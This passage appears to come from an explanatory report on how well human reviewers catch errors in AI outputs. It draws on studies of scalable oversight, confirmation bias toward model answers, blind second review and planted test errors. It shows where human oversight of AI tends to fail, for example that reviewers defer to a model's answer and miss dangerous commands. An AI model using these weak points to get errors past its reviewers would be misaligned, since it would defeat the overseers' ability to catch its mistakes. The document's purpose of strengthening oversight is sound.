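| Having two people search | Mixed results |
| A burst of common targets with feedback | Effect reduced |

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the burst of common targets also increased false alarms in the original experiments. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports two more remedies that work in the laboratory, but an employer who gave reviewers false feedback would risk losing their trust.

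Unlike a baggage screener, who isn't told that the bag is safe before searching the X-ray image, a reviewer who sees an AI's answer first may look for reasons to accept it. One possible safeguard is to have people record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, did this in two studies of scalable oversight, the attempt to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

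In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they gave their own estimate, discussed it with a language model and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

After the discussion, the average probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their final accuracy was 71%, compared with 75% for the model alone. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. This overstates how often they caught errors themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the correct answer during the discussion. The overall accuracy implies a false rejection rate of about 18%, which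 gives a J of about 0.2.

Judging first therefore didn't stop people from deferring to the model, and it didn't in the heart-sound study either. But the first judgment is still useful if the organisation stores it separately, because the AI's answer can't have influenced it. Reviewers must know enough to judge alone, though. Recchia and colleagues' participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model, barely better than guessing.

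Half the participants also read model-generated arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, though the latter result came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. Their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. This safeguard would be most useful where a missed error has serious consequences.

The second study gave people much more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question after they had seen GPT-4's answer. A group of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, and half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help. Accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer.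 Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer.

#### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person judges the output without knowing the first verdict. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and wrongly reject 20% of good outputs, their mistakes are independent, and either can reject an output, together they catch 91% of errors but wrongly reject 36% of good outputs. J, the share of errors caught minus the share of good outputs rejected, rises only from 0.50 to 0.55 for twice the work, unless a third person settles the disagreements.

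The evidence for using two reviewers is mixed, as the table of remedies shows, but in some of the failures the pairs worked together and so weren't independent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each case. Planting errors is cheaper than reviewing everything twice, but an organisation that can afford a second reader shouldn't assume that planted errors will do better.

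#### Smaller workloads

Reviewers need a smaller workload when the existing one makes reading impossible, as it did for Cigna's busiest medical director. The evidence that further reductions help is weaker. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and participants in Yan's experiment who received fewer requests didn't judge them better. The laboratory results on forced delays and the freelancers' 20 minutes of research also suggest that extra time does little to help reviewers who aren't looking for mistakes or who are looking for confirmation.

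#### Recording "not checked"

Reviewers who run out of time usually have to choose between approving and rejecting. A third option, "not checked", would let them say that they didn't review the item. No experiment appears to have tested how this option affects models later trained on the labels, but its effect on the labels themselves is easy to calculate.

In the worked example, 100 of the 1,000 outputs were bad. A reviewer of the same outputs might have time to check 200 as carefully as the careful reader did, and let the other 800 through.

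| | Everything let through marked "approved" | Unread outputs marked "not checked" |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs marked "approved" | 980 | 180 |
| Bad share of these | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| Outputs marked "not checked" | 0 | 800 |

The developer loses 800 labels that contained no information about quality and can trust the remaining 180 much more. The organisation can also see that nobody reviewed 80% of its outputs, which the first version of the record would have hidden.

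This works only if reviewers can admit they didn't check without being punished. If a manager sets a target of zero unchecked outputs, reviewers will go back to pressing "approve". Planted errors can reveal this, because a reviewer who catches few of them in outputs they marked as checked is probably not checking.

### Objections to planted errors

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Someone has to think of them or find them, so they tend to be mistakes people already know how to recognise. A reviewer could catch 90% of them and still miss a kind of error nobody has noticed. Outsiders can't use TIP to judge how serious this problem is, because its performance data are secret. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but outsiders can't compare that with the screeners' TIP scores.

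A blind second review of a random sample offers a partial check. Suppose the second reviewer finds real errors in 40 outputs, an expert confirms them, and the first reviewer had rejected ten of those outputs. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate on real errors is then 25%. If the first reviewer catches 80% of planted errors, the planted ones are probably too easy. The 25% estimate can be too high, since both reviewers may find the obvious errors and miss the rest.

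Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted items. Feedback makes this more likely because it shows them which items were tests. They might notice an old date, a familiar customer name or the style of an earlier version of the AI. The catch rate would then measure how well they recognise tests. An employer can check for this by comparing results on new and reused items, or by asking reviewers to guess which items were planted. If they guess well, the employer needs new test items.

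Testing takes reviewers' attention away from real outputs. One planted error per 100 outputs takes about 1% of the reviewer's time, a small loss compared with not knowing whether the other 99% achieves anything. Planting enough errors to counteract the prevalence effect takes more time. If 1% of real outputs are bad, raising the share of bad outputs in the queue to 10% requires 100 planted errors for every 1,000 real outputs. The reviewer then has 10% more work, and ten of every 11 errors in the queue are planted. That may be worthwhile for medical images but not for routine emails.

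Employers might prefer to measure review time, which is free and requires no deception. It can expose reviews as short as Cigna's, but a long review may still miss the error. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, when the researchers planted targets, students took about 6% longer to decide that no target was present but got no better at finding the letter that was never planted. Reviewers could also easily meet a minimum review time by leaving the file open.
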